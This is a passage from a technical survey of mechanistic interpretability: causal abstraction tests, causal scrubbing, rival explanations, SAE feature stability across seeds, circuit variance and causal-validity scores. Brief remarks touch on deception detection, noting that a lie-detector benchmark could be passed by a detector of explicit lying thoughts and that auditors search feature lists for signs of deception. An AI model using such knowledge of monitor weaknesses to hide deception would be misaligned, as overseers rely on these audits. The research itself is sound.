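$$N\big(b;\ L \leftarrow L(s)\big) = A\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

where $N$ is the network's output, $L$ is the site, $A$ is the algorithm's output, and $V$ is the variable that the site supposedly holds. In practice, researchers sample pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the two sides agree. An accuracy above zero may mean nothing. If the inputs are random digits, two of them have the same partial sum 6.7% of the time, so a site that the network ignores would still score 6.7%. On a task with two equally likely answers, it could score about 50%.

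The partial sum might also be spread over several neurons. Call it $S$, call the third number $x_3$, and let two neurons hold

$$n_1 = 2S + x_3 \qquad n_2 = S - 2x_3$$

The network then computes its output as $(3n_1 - n_2)/5$, which equals $S + x_3$. The neurons' values are 9 and −3 on the base input, and 29 and 2 on the source. Copying only $n_1$ from the source gives an output of 18, and copying only $n_2$ gives 5, so neither neuron passes the test. But the combination $(2n_1 + n_2)/5$ always equals $S$. Raising it from 3 to 12 without changing $x_3$ sets the neurons to 27 and 6, and the output is 15.

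*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general theory from Geiger and colleagues, includes distributed swaps of this kind. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the search for the right combination. It uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activations until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

Someone still has to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to these methods, warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real causal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead presents a method for training a network to have the structure of an algorithm chosen in advance.

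### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a second formal test, and Gao recommends it for testing circuits. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*. Redwood used it to study how a small language model continues a repeated pattern and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

For the adding network, the hypothesis implies that the site's activations should be interchangeable across inputs with the same partial sum. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can replace the site's activation with its activation on (0, 3, 8), since 0 + 3 is also 3. The output should still be 6. The researcher also replaces every activation that the hypothesis leaves out with its value on a random input.

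Under an interchange intervention, the hypothesis predicts a specific change in the output, from 6 to 15 in the earlier example, whereas under scrubbing it predicts no change. If the network ignores the site, the interchange intervention exposes the error because the output stays at 6. Swapping equivalent values at the site would not expose it, because the predicted output is 6 anyway. Scrubbing exposes it by randomly replacing values elsewhere, which disrupts the route the network actually uses. Scrubbing therefore tests whether the parts named in the hypothesis are enough to produce the behaviour, while an interchange intervention tests the role of one variable in an otherwise normal run.

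Causal scrubbing can give high scores to hypotheses that explain nothing. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of every input matters everywhere allows no replacements, so the behaviour cannot change and the score is perfect. A good score is informative only when the hypothesis allows many replacements.

### Several explanations can pass

Neither test guarantees that a successful explanation is the only one. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine it. Joshi and colleagues apply the term to explanations, but add that evidence may only narrow the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the evidence does not distinguish.

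Méloux and colleagues studied whether explanations are unique in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks learned simple logical functions. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed different interpretations. Different algorithms also achieved perfect interchange accuracy on the same network, and even a single algorithm perfectly matched more than one subspace of the activations.

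A network that adds three numbers can show how rival algorithms pass a swap test. Suppose one layer has three neurons that store the three inputs, and the next step adds them all at once, so the network never computes a partial sum. A researcher nevertheless proposes that the network first adds the first two numbers, and treats the sum of the first two neurons as the variable to swap. With the same base and source as before, the swap must raise this sum from 3 to 12. Splitting the increase evenly sets the three neurons to 5.5, 6.5 and 3, and the network outputs 15, which matches the researcher's prediction.

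A second researcher proposes that the network first adds the last two numbers. Their sum is 5 on the base input and 13 on the source, so the predicted output is 1 + 13 = 14. Splitting the increase of 8 evenly between the last two neurons sets the three neurons to 1, 6 and 7, and the output is 14. Both hypotheses will pass for every pair of inputs, so more swaps at this layer cannot distinguish them. They differ only in the order of the steps, and the network has no such order.

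The first researcher could also have raised the second neuron alone to 11, which again gives 15. The same algorithm therefore fits the layer in more than one way.

Studying small networks that learn a single function does not show how many rival explanations a large model allows, but rival explanations also occur in language models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that they may be the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, because different ways of carrying out the analysis can yield distinct circuits for the same behaviour. This also makes reliability harder to judge, because two runs that return different circuits could both be right.

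### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The problem gets worse as the method for locating variables becomes more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this method an alignment map. It converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables, on which the researcher performs swaps, and then converts the result back. DAS uses linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of neurons. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, and without it, Sutter and colleagues prove, any network matches any algorithm under five assumptions:

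1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts of finite length.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations reveal exactly which input the network received. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore act as a giant lookup table. For each combination of base and source, it can convert the swapped variables into an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

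These assumptions are plausible, with some exceptions. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds before training in transformers, the standard architecture of language models. The third can fail because of limits in the output layer, though in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on two tasks. In one, a small network had to decide whether two comparisons, "are the first two items equal?" and "are the last two items equal?", have the same answer. With linear maps, interchange accuracy dropped sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the earlier layers hold the comparisons in a more accessible form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was near its maximum at every layer, so the evidence for that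 difference disappeared. A non-linear map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

The other task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, as in the earlier example with Mary and John. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless matched an algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the match cannot describe how they do it. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

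For one algorithm in the comparison task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of trained map. Further experiments suggested that the layer contained the necessary information but that the non-linear map was too small to use it.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, as one would expect if it measured something the model had learned.

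Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Other researchers have found concepts that models store non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Even with only linear maps, the network with three storage neurons fits two rival algorithms.

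A second reply is to test the map on unfamiliar data, since a lookup table should fail on inputs it does not contain. Sutter and colleagues' maps generalised well to ordinary test data, but interchange accuracy was low when the test set used different names from the training set. The test data therefore need to differ in content from the training data, and a random held-out sample of sentences is not enough.

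Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. An accuracy of 95% on the trained network means little if the untrained copy reaches 90%, and much more if it reaches 10%. This comparison resembles earlier work on probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. Researchers worried that a powerful probe might memorise the answers, so they proposed random control tasks and penalties for complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that this debate never produced an agreed solution. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features and explicitly trading off accuracy against complexity elsewhere.

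### Accepting an equivalence class

The other response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation might be good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour or lets people control it. For those who want a unique explanation, they discuss stricter criteria and combining several complementary criteria.

Joshi and colleagues propose stating the equivalence class and checking whether it is narrow enough for the task. A classifier that detects one concept can work under any invertible linear mixing of the variables, because the mixing preserves the information it needs. Steering requires the target concept's variables to be separate from those of other concepts, though they can mix with one another. Editing a single piece of knowledge may require separating each variable from all the others.

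Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE variant that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, except for their order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together in the data. The guarantee concerns what the activations contain, so showing that the model uses the recovered features still requires an intervention.

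This also matters for the pragmatic case for proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The benchmark in Google DeepMind's lie-detector example doesn't meet this condition, because a detector of explicit thoughts about lying could pass the benchmark as easily as a detector of deception could.

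### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on which explanation they wanted, finding it might take too much computation. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible sets of heads. Limiting the search to small circuits can still leave too many sets to test. There are 487,344 sets of three heads, but roughly $3 \times 10^{28}$ sets of 26.

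A problem with a huge number of candidates can still be easy if an algorithm can skip nearly all of them. Complexity theory studies whether such an algorithm can exist. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed a range of circuit-finding problems for simple layered networks. They proved that many are intractable in the worst case, often even when an approximate answer would do, while some more modest versions are tractable. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued that this hardness would remain even if researchers overcame every other obstacle to understanding a network.

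Checking whether a circuit agrees with the full network on every possible input is hard because a network can represent any logical formula. Its inputs are the formula's true-or-false variables, and it outputs 1 when the formula is true. A circuit that always outputs 0 agrees with this network on every input only if no combination of values makes the formula true. A method that always answered the circuit question quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether any given logical formula can be true, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Checking agreement on a single given input is easy, since it only requires running both and comparing their outputs.

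*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) distinguishes the problem of finding the smallest possible circuit (the minimum circuit) from that of finding one with no removable parts (a minimal circuit). On a fixed set of prompts, a researcher can find a minimal circuit by deleting components one at a time and restoring any whose loss changes the behaviour, repeating until nothing more can be removed. For 144 heads, this takes at most 10,440 tests. ACDC works in a broadly similar way, but removes connections instead of heads.

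The circuit that remains can depend on the order in which components are deleted. Suppose component A can produce the behaviour alone, and so can B and C together. Deleting A first leaves B and C, which are then both needed. Deleting B first makes C unnecessary, so only A remains. Both circuits are minimal, because nothing more can be deleted from either, but only A is minimum, meaning that no smaller circuit produces the behaviour.

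No single component is necessary in this example, but every working circuit contains A or B. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* calls a set like {A, B} vital. Ablating components one at a time would not reveal this set, because the behaviour survives each ablation. The experimenter would have to disable A and B together, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the size of the set.

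Worst-case results apply to the hardest possible networks, including ones wired to encode logic puzzles. Training may never produce such networks. Programs that solve logical formulas face the same worst-case hardness but still handle many large industrial problems by exploiting their structure. Trained models may have helpful structure too. Adolfi and colleagues describe the hope that networks carry out their capabilities through small circuits as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, that alone would not make the circuits easy to find. Under standard assumptions, the theorems rule out a fast method that is certain to find the smallest circuit in every network. Experiments are needed to determine whether search is practical on the networks people train.

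## Whether repeated runs agree

Rival explanations are possible in theory. To measure how often they turn up in practice, researchers repeat an analysis of a real model and change only one thing that should not matter. If the results differ, they know where the difference came from. Automated interpretability has five main sources of variation:

| What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The seed, a number that determines an SAE's random starting weights | Target model, training data, settings |
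| The sample of texts or prompts, or its size | Target model, task, method |
| Settings, such as how the method averages scores or ablates components | Target model, task, prompts |
| The wording of the prompts | Target model, the task as a person would describe it |
| Random choices by the explainer | The component and the evidence about it |

### Measuring agreement

Features in an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers first pair them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose the average similarity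 of the matched pairs as a standard measure:

$$\text{Agreement}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\cos(a_i,b_j)|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are features from runs $A$ and $B$, $n$ is the number of features in each, and $M$ is a one-to-one matching. With $R$ runs, the overall score is the average over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{Mean agreement} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\text{Agreement}(A_r,A_s)$$

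Suppose two runs with four features each give matched pairs with cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, which average 0.66. Many researchers instead count the pairs above a threshold of 0.7, and by that measure only half the features agree. Four pairs that all had a cosine of 0.66 would give the same average, but none would pass the threshold. The same method can therefore look moderately stable or completely unstable if a report gives only one of these numbers.

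Chance also contributes to the average. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, the one closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Matched pairs with a cosine near 0.15 are probably unrelated.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed differed. They then matched the features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

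Only 42% of the features were shared. Most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated, so the exact threshold matters less here than in the four-pair example. For a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. Someone who labelled every feature in one of those SAEs and then retrained it with a new seed would find close counterparts for only about 39,000 of them.

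Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on another layer of Pythia-160M, running each group of settings three times. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, reached a mean agreement of about 0.80.

Part of the gap comes from how agreement was summarized, but Song and colleagues' SAEs also seem to have been more consistent. In one of their comparisons, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so a threshold count would also have been fairly high. Their dictionaries were half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 reflects what careful tuning can achieve rather than how a typical SAE will perform.

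In the largest seed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar decoder direction. A feature that reappears in $X$ of them has an estimated reappearance rate of $X/95$. The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell between these thresholds.

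The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. ReLU SAEs, the original design, were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Greater stability did not always mean lower accuracy. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, matched the best TopK score with a third as many unstable features.

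Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. A likely reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs almost never fired. Such features match poorly and lower the average. Researchers therefore haven't settled which architecture is most stable, and the answer may depend on how they treat rare features.

Rare features are less consistent between runs in every design. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest group of features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common group.

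In theory, features should be consistent across runs in favourable conditions. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most $k$ features, and that no two different combinations of $k$ features produce the same activation. With enough varied examples and perfect reconstruction, the features are then unique apart from their order and scale. The theorem that Song and colleagues use relies on a special set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features. A toy problem with 16 features, 3 of them active, would need 940,800 examples by this formula, but their TopK SAE matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97 using only 50,000. For a real SAE with thousands of features, the formula gives a number far beyond any dataset, so the theorem explains why consistency is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

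### More training data

Extra data helps, though some measures barely register it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smaller amounts. The features were not. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the results were:

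| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner | Same partner, with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

One could claim from the middle column that two thirds of the features persist when the data is cut a hundredfold, or from the last column that almost none do. The labels suggest that the stricter measure, in the last column, is the better one. In one moderately similar matched pair, the explainer labelled the first feature as words about medicine, particularly cancer, and the second as mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

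Longer training does not fully remove seed dependence. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training of their main SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

### Different valid features or noise

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. On this view, two runs may find different valid parts of a larger set. Song and colleagues showed something similar with artificial data generated from 80 known features. They trained SAEs with room for 160 features. Each run matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With spare room, an SAE can learn several good approximations to one true feature, and different runs learn different ones.

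Agreement also falls when the SAE is too small to represent all the true features. When the data contained 800 true features and the SAE had room for 80, similarity to the true features was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, so researchers cannot tell these cases apart by the agreement score alone.

Adding seeds gives some information about the size of the larger set. Across nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose still found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, the share missing from all eight others would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. So a large group of features must have a far lower chance than the rest. Either the larger set is very large, or many of these features are products of a particular run.

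Some features that appeared in only one SAE still had excellent labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on detection. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Labels for those features could still get high detection scores, but the share of stable features collapsed, revealing a failure that the label scores missed.

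Measured effects are better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing the stable ones. This suggests most unstable features matter little on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a feature that matters only in rare and important situations.

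Unstable features are not random directions either. Those from one run mostly lie in the same lower-dimensional region of the activations as those from another. An invented example shows how individual features can change while the region stays the same. One run learns three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Positive combinations of either set can reach every point in the plane, yet the nearest match for any direction has a cosine of 0.5 and fails the 0.7 threshold. (The formula with absolute values would pair each direction with its exact opposite and report perfect agreement, so the treatment of signs matters too.)

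To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features, of which 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for all of them in a real model.

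A third possibility, therefore, is that the region is real but its division into features is arbitrary. Three results together would suggest that a seed-specific feature belongs to a larger valid set: it reappears as researchers add seeds, it affects the model's output in a way that a random direction does not, and the same procedure fails to find it in an untrained model. If only the region reappears, researchers should describe the region rather than label each direction separately.

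Combining runs can also make a dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But some of its features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that seed-dependent directions contribute to reconstruction.

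### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit depends on the prompts that researchers use to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Testing every connection by patching is slow, so they used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once. EAP scores each connection by multiplying the change in its activation between a normal and a corrupted prompt by the output's sensitivity to that activation. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity at several points between the two prompts. Both methods average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections.

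The standard measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three tasks: choosing the right one of two names, making a verb agree with its subject, and predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. They drew 100 samples with replacement from each original dataset, so that each sample left out some prompts and repeated others, and reran the method on each sample. They also ran it on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts.

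| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections, and an index of 0.8 corresponds to about 89%. Overlap was generally lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2, which is a bad sign for work on larger models.

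Some of this variation comes from the target model. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2, a connection's effect often varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the average. Choosing a circuit then amplifies small differences, because a tiny change in score can move a connection across the cut-off.

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The error of 0.440 in the first row means that many of those circuits did not reproduce the behaviour they were supposed to explain. Disagreement between poor circuits is weaker evidence of whether good circuits would agree. The averages also cover different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

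A better estimate of each connection's effect can reduce the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace EAP-IG's score with one that follows the activation step by step:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ between the corrupted and normal prompts, and $g_k$ is the output's sensitivity to it. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first step, where the sensitivity is 1, and from 9 to 10 in the second, where it is 5. The output changes by 9 + 5 = 14, and CEAP gives 14. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average sensitivity of 3 and gives 30.

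Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts per task. Across samples, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful. So part of the instability comes from errors in the estimate that better methods can correct.

### Settings and wording

Changing the method's settings can produce an almost entirely different circuit. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the year task in one Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. One circuit had an index of only 0.086 with the typical circuit, although their circuit errors were nearly the same. On the names task, the lowest index was 0.071.

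These figures look worse than they are because the circuits were tiny. The 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 connections that share 3. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The 0.071 comes from circuits of 9 and 6 connections that share 1, and the outputs of circuits on that task differed from the full model's on roughly 70% to 80% of inputs. The result on the year task is more troubling, since circuits with little in common performed equally well.

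When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise, the circuit they found also changed with the amount of noise. Changing the amount arguably changes the question being studied, since the parts of a model that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one. Researchers should therefore report the amount of noise as part of the finding.

The circuit found can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none between the groups.

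The studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues averaged each circuit over a whole dataset and did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging over both groups of templates could give a stable circuit that describes neither group well.

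If a model uses different routes for different wordings, an accurate method should return different circuits. The results suggest that, for some tasks, changing the wording is not as harmless as it was supposed to be. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem. A more modest option is to claim a circuit only for the templates tested.

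Variation between prompts does not always indicate a problem. Wu and colleagues attribute most very bad faithfulness scores on single prompts to how the score is calculated rather than to faults in the circuit. Like counterfactual effect recovery, the faithfulness score is a ratio that becomes extreme when the full model's effect is close to zero.

### Circuits with stability guarantees

Some methods can guarantee that a circuit will survive small changes to the dataset. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run any circuit-finding algorithm many times, deleting each example with probability $p$ before each run. They certify that a component belongs to the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and that it doesn't if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, the method abstains.

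The guarantee covers up to $r$ added, removed or replaced examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose $r$ examples are replaced. A run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, in which case the replacement makes no difference. The component's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r$ is at least $1.5-\tau$, which gives the formula. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers up to five replaced examples.

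That guarantee is narrow for a dataset of 1,000 prompts, especially compared with resampling, which typically leaves out more than a third of them. It also doesn't cover new templates or different settings, and the underlying algorithm could make the same mistake in every run. Still, leaving out uncertain components seems to help in practice. In their best cases, Anani and colleagues report 56% higher accuracy on unfamiliar images, and 80% fewer connections in language-model circuits at equal or better accuracy.

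The methods in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can prove that a circuit remains faithful over a continuous range of inputs or patched values, whereas ordinary tests check only a sample. Even with this guarantee, editing the dataset used to find the circuit could produce a different one.

### Randomness in the explainer

Even when the component is fixed, the explainer may describe it differently from run to run. Haklay and colleagues ran their agent three times on each task because its output can vary substantially. The SAE and circuit studies above do not isolate this source of variation.

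Song and colleagues come closest to testing whether repeated runs agree. They asked a language model to rate how similar the labels of matched features were, from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for the pairs least similar in direction to 8.3 for the most similar, so features that point the same way usually get similar labels. Because the researchers did not label the same feature twice as a control, we can't tell whether the remaining disagreement comes from the features or the explainer.

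A direct test would give several explainers the same feature and text fragments, then repeat each request. It should compare the activations the labels predict as well as their wording, because labels as different as "years" and "four-digit dates" may predict nearly the same activations. Similar wording can also lead to different predictions, as with "the year 2000" and "the years 2000 and 2001", which differ on every mention of 2001.

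### What a report should contain

Barez and colleagues include stability among their five dimensions, but besides a single stability score, readers need to know how many runs the researchers made and what changed between them. If a feature reappears in all of $n$ further runs, the lowest reappearance rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Further runs, all successful | Lowest plausible reappearance rate |
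|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

Song and colleagues' experiments used three runs, which provide two comparisons for each feature. That is enough to estimate average agreement across thousands of features but not to establish that any one feature is stable.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling one stable, though they say a firmer threshold needs wider discussion. Reports should also give the circuit's error, since an empty circuit would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. They should also show the results under other reasonable settings.

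Four runs give six pairwise comparisons, but one unusual run affects three of them. Treating the six as independent would make the confidence interval for agreement too narrow, so researchers should calculate it by resampling whole runs.

A report should list stable findings separately from those that depend on the seed or sample. For an SAE, it should give each feature's reappearance rate beside its label, and for a circuit, the share of resamples in which each connection appears. Researchers shouldn't discard the unstable list, because rare features are the most likely to end up there. An auditor looking for signs of deception would have to search both lists and check anything from the unstable one against further runs before relying on it.

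## Whether explanations survive intervention experiments

An explanation can appear in every run and still name a component that the model does not use. Researchers check for this by intervening on the component. The five-dimension framework described earlier summarises the result in three scores, which make up its causal validity dimension.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

As before, $f$ is the target model, $S$ the component, $\tilde h$ the replacement value and $M$ a number computed from the output. Write $\bar S$ for everything outside the component and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts that call for a behaviour $B$. Then

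$$\text{Necessity} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h]}))]}{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x))]} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x_{[\bar S\leftarrow\tilde h]}))]}{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x))]}$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}$$

Here $s(S,B)$ is the average change in $M$ from intervening on the component, and the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

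Suppose the model scores 4.0 on the year task. Ablating a component lowers the score to 1.0, an effect of 3.0. Ablating everything except that component gives a score of 2.4. Ablating the component also lowers the scores on two control tasks, say comparing prices and naming capitals, by 1.0 and 2.0.

| Score | Calculation | Result | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − 1.0/4.0 | 0.75 | The component responds to years, but the model finds the answer without it |
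| Sufficiency | 2.4/4.0 | 0.60 | Most of the work happens outside the component |
| Specificity | 3.0/(3.0 + 1.0 + 2.0) | 0.50 | Removing the component just damages the model in general |

In this example, the model relies on the component for the year task. But the component cannot produce the full behaviour alone, and half of the measured effect is on other tasks.

If the score is zero when everything is ablated, the component alone contributes 2.4 and the rest of the model alone contributes 1.0, for a total of 3.4. The remaining 0.6 of the full score of 4.0 appears only when both are working, so necessity and sufficiency can't be read as shares of credit.

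Specificity depends heavily on which control tasks the researcher chooses. With three behaviours, a component that affected all of them equally would score 0.33, so 0.50 is not far above the score for indiscriminate damage. If the researcher added ten more control tasks with an effect of 0.3 on each, specificity would also fall to 0.33, although the component had not changed. The score means little unless the researcher lists the control tasks and measures all the effects on a comparable scale.

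### Labels written from correlations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran an early causal test of automated labels, auditing GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first measured how well the labels matched the neurons' activity. They drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate, as the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1.

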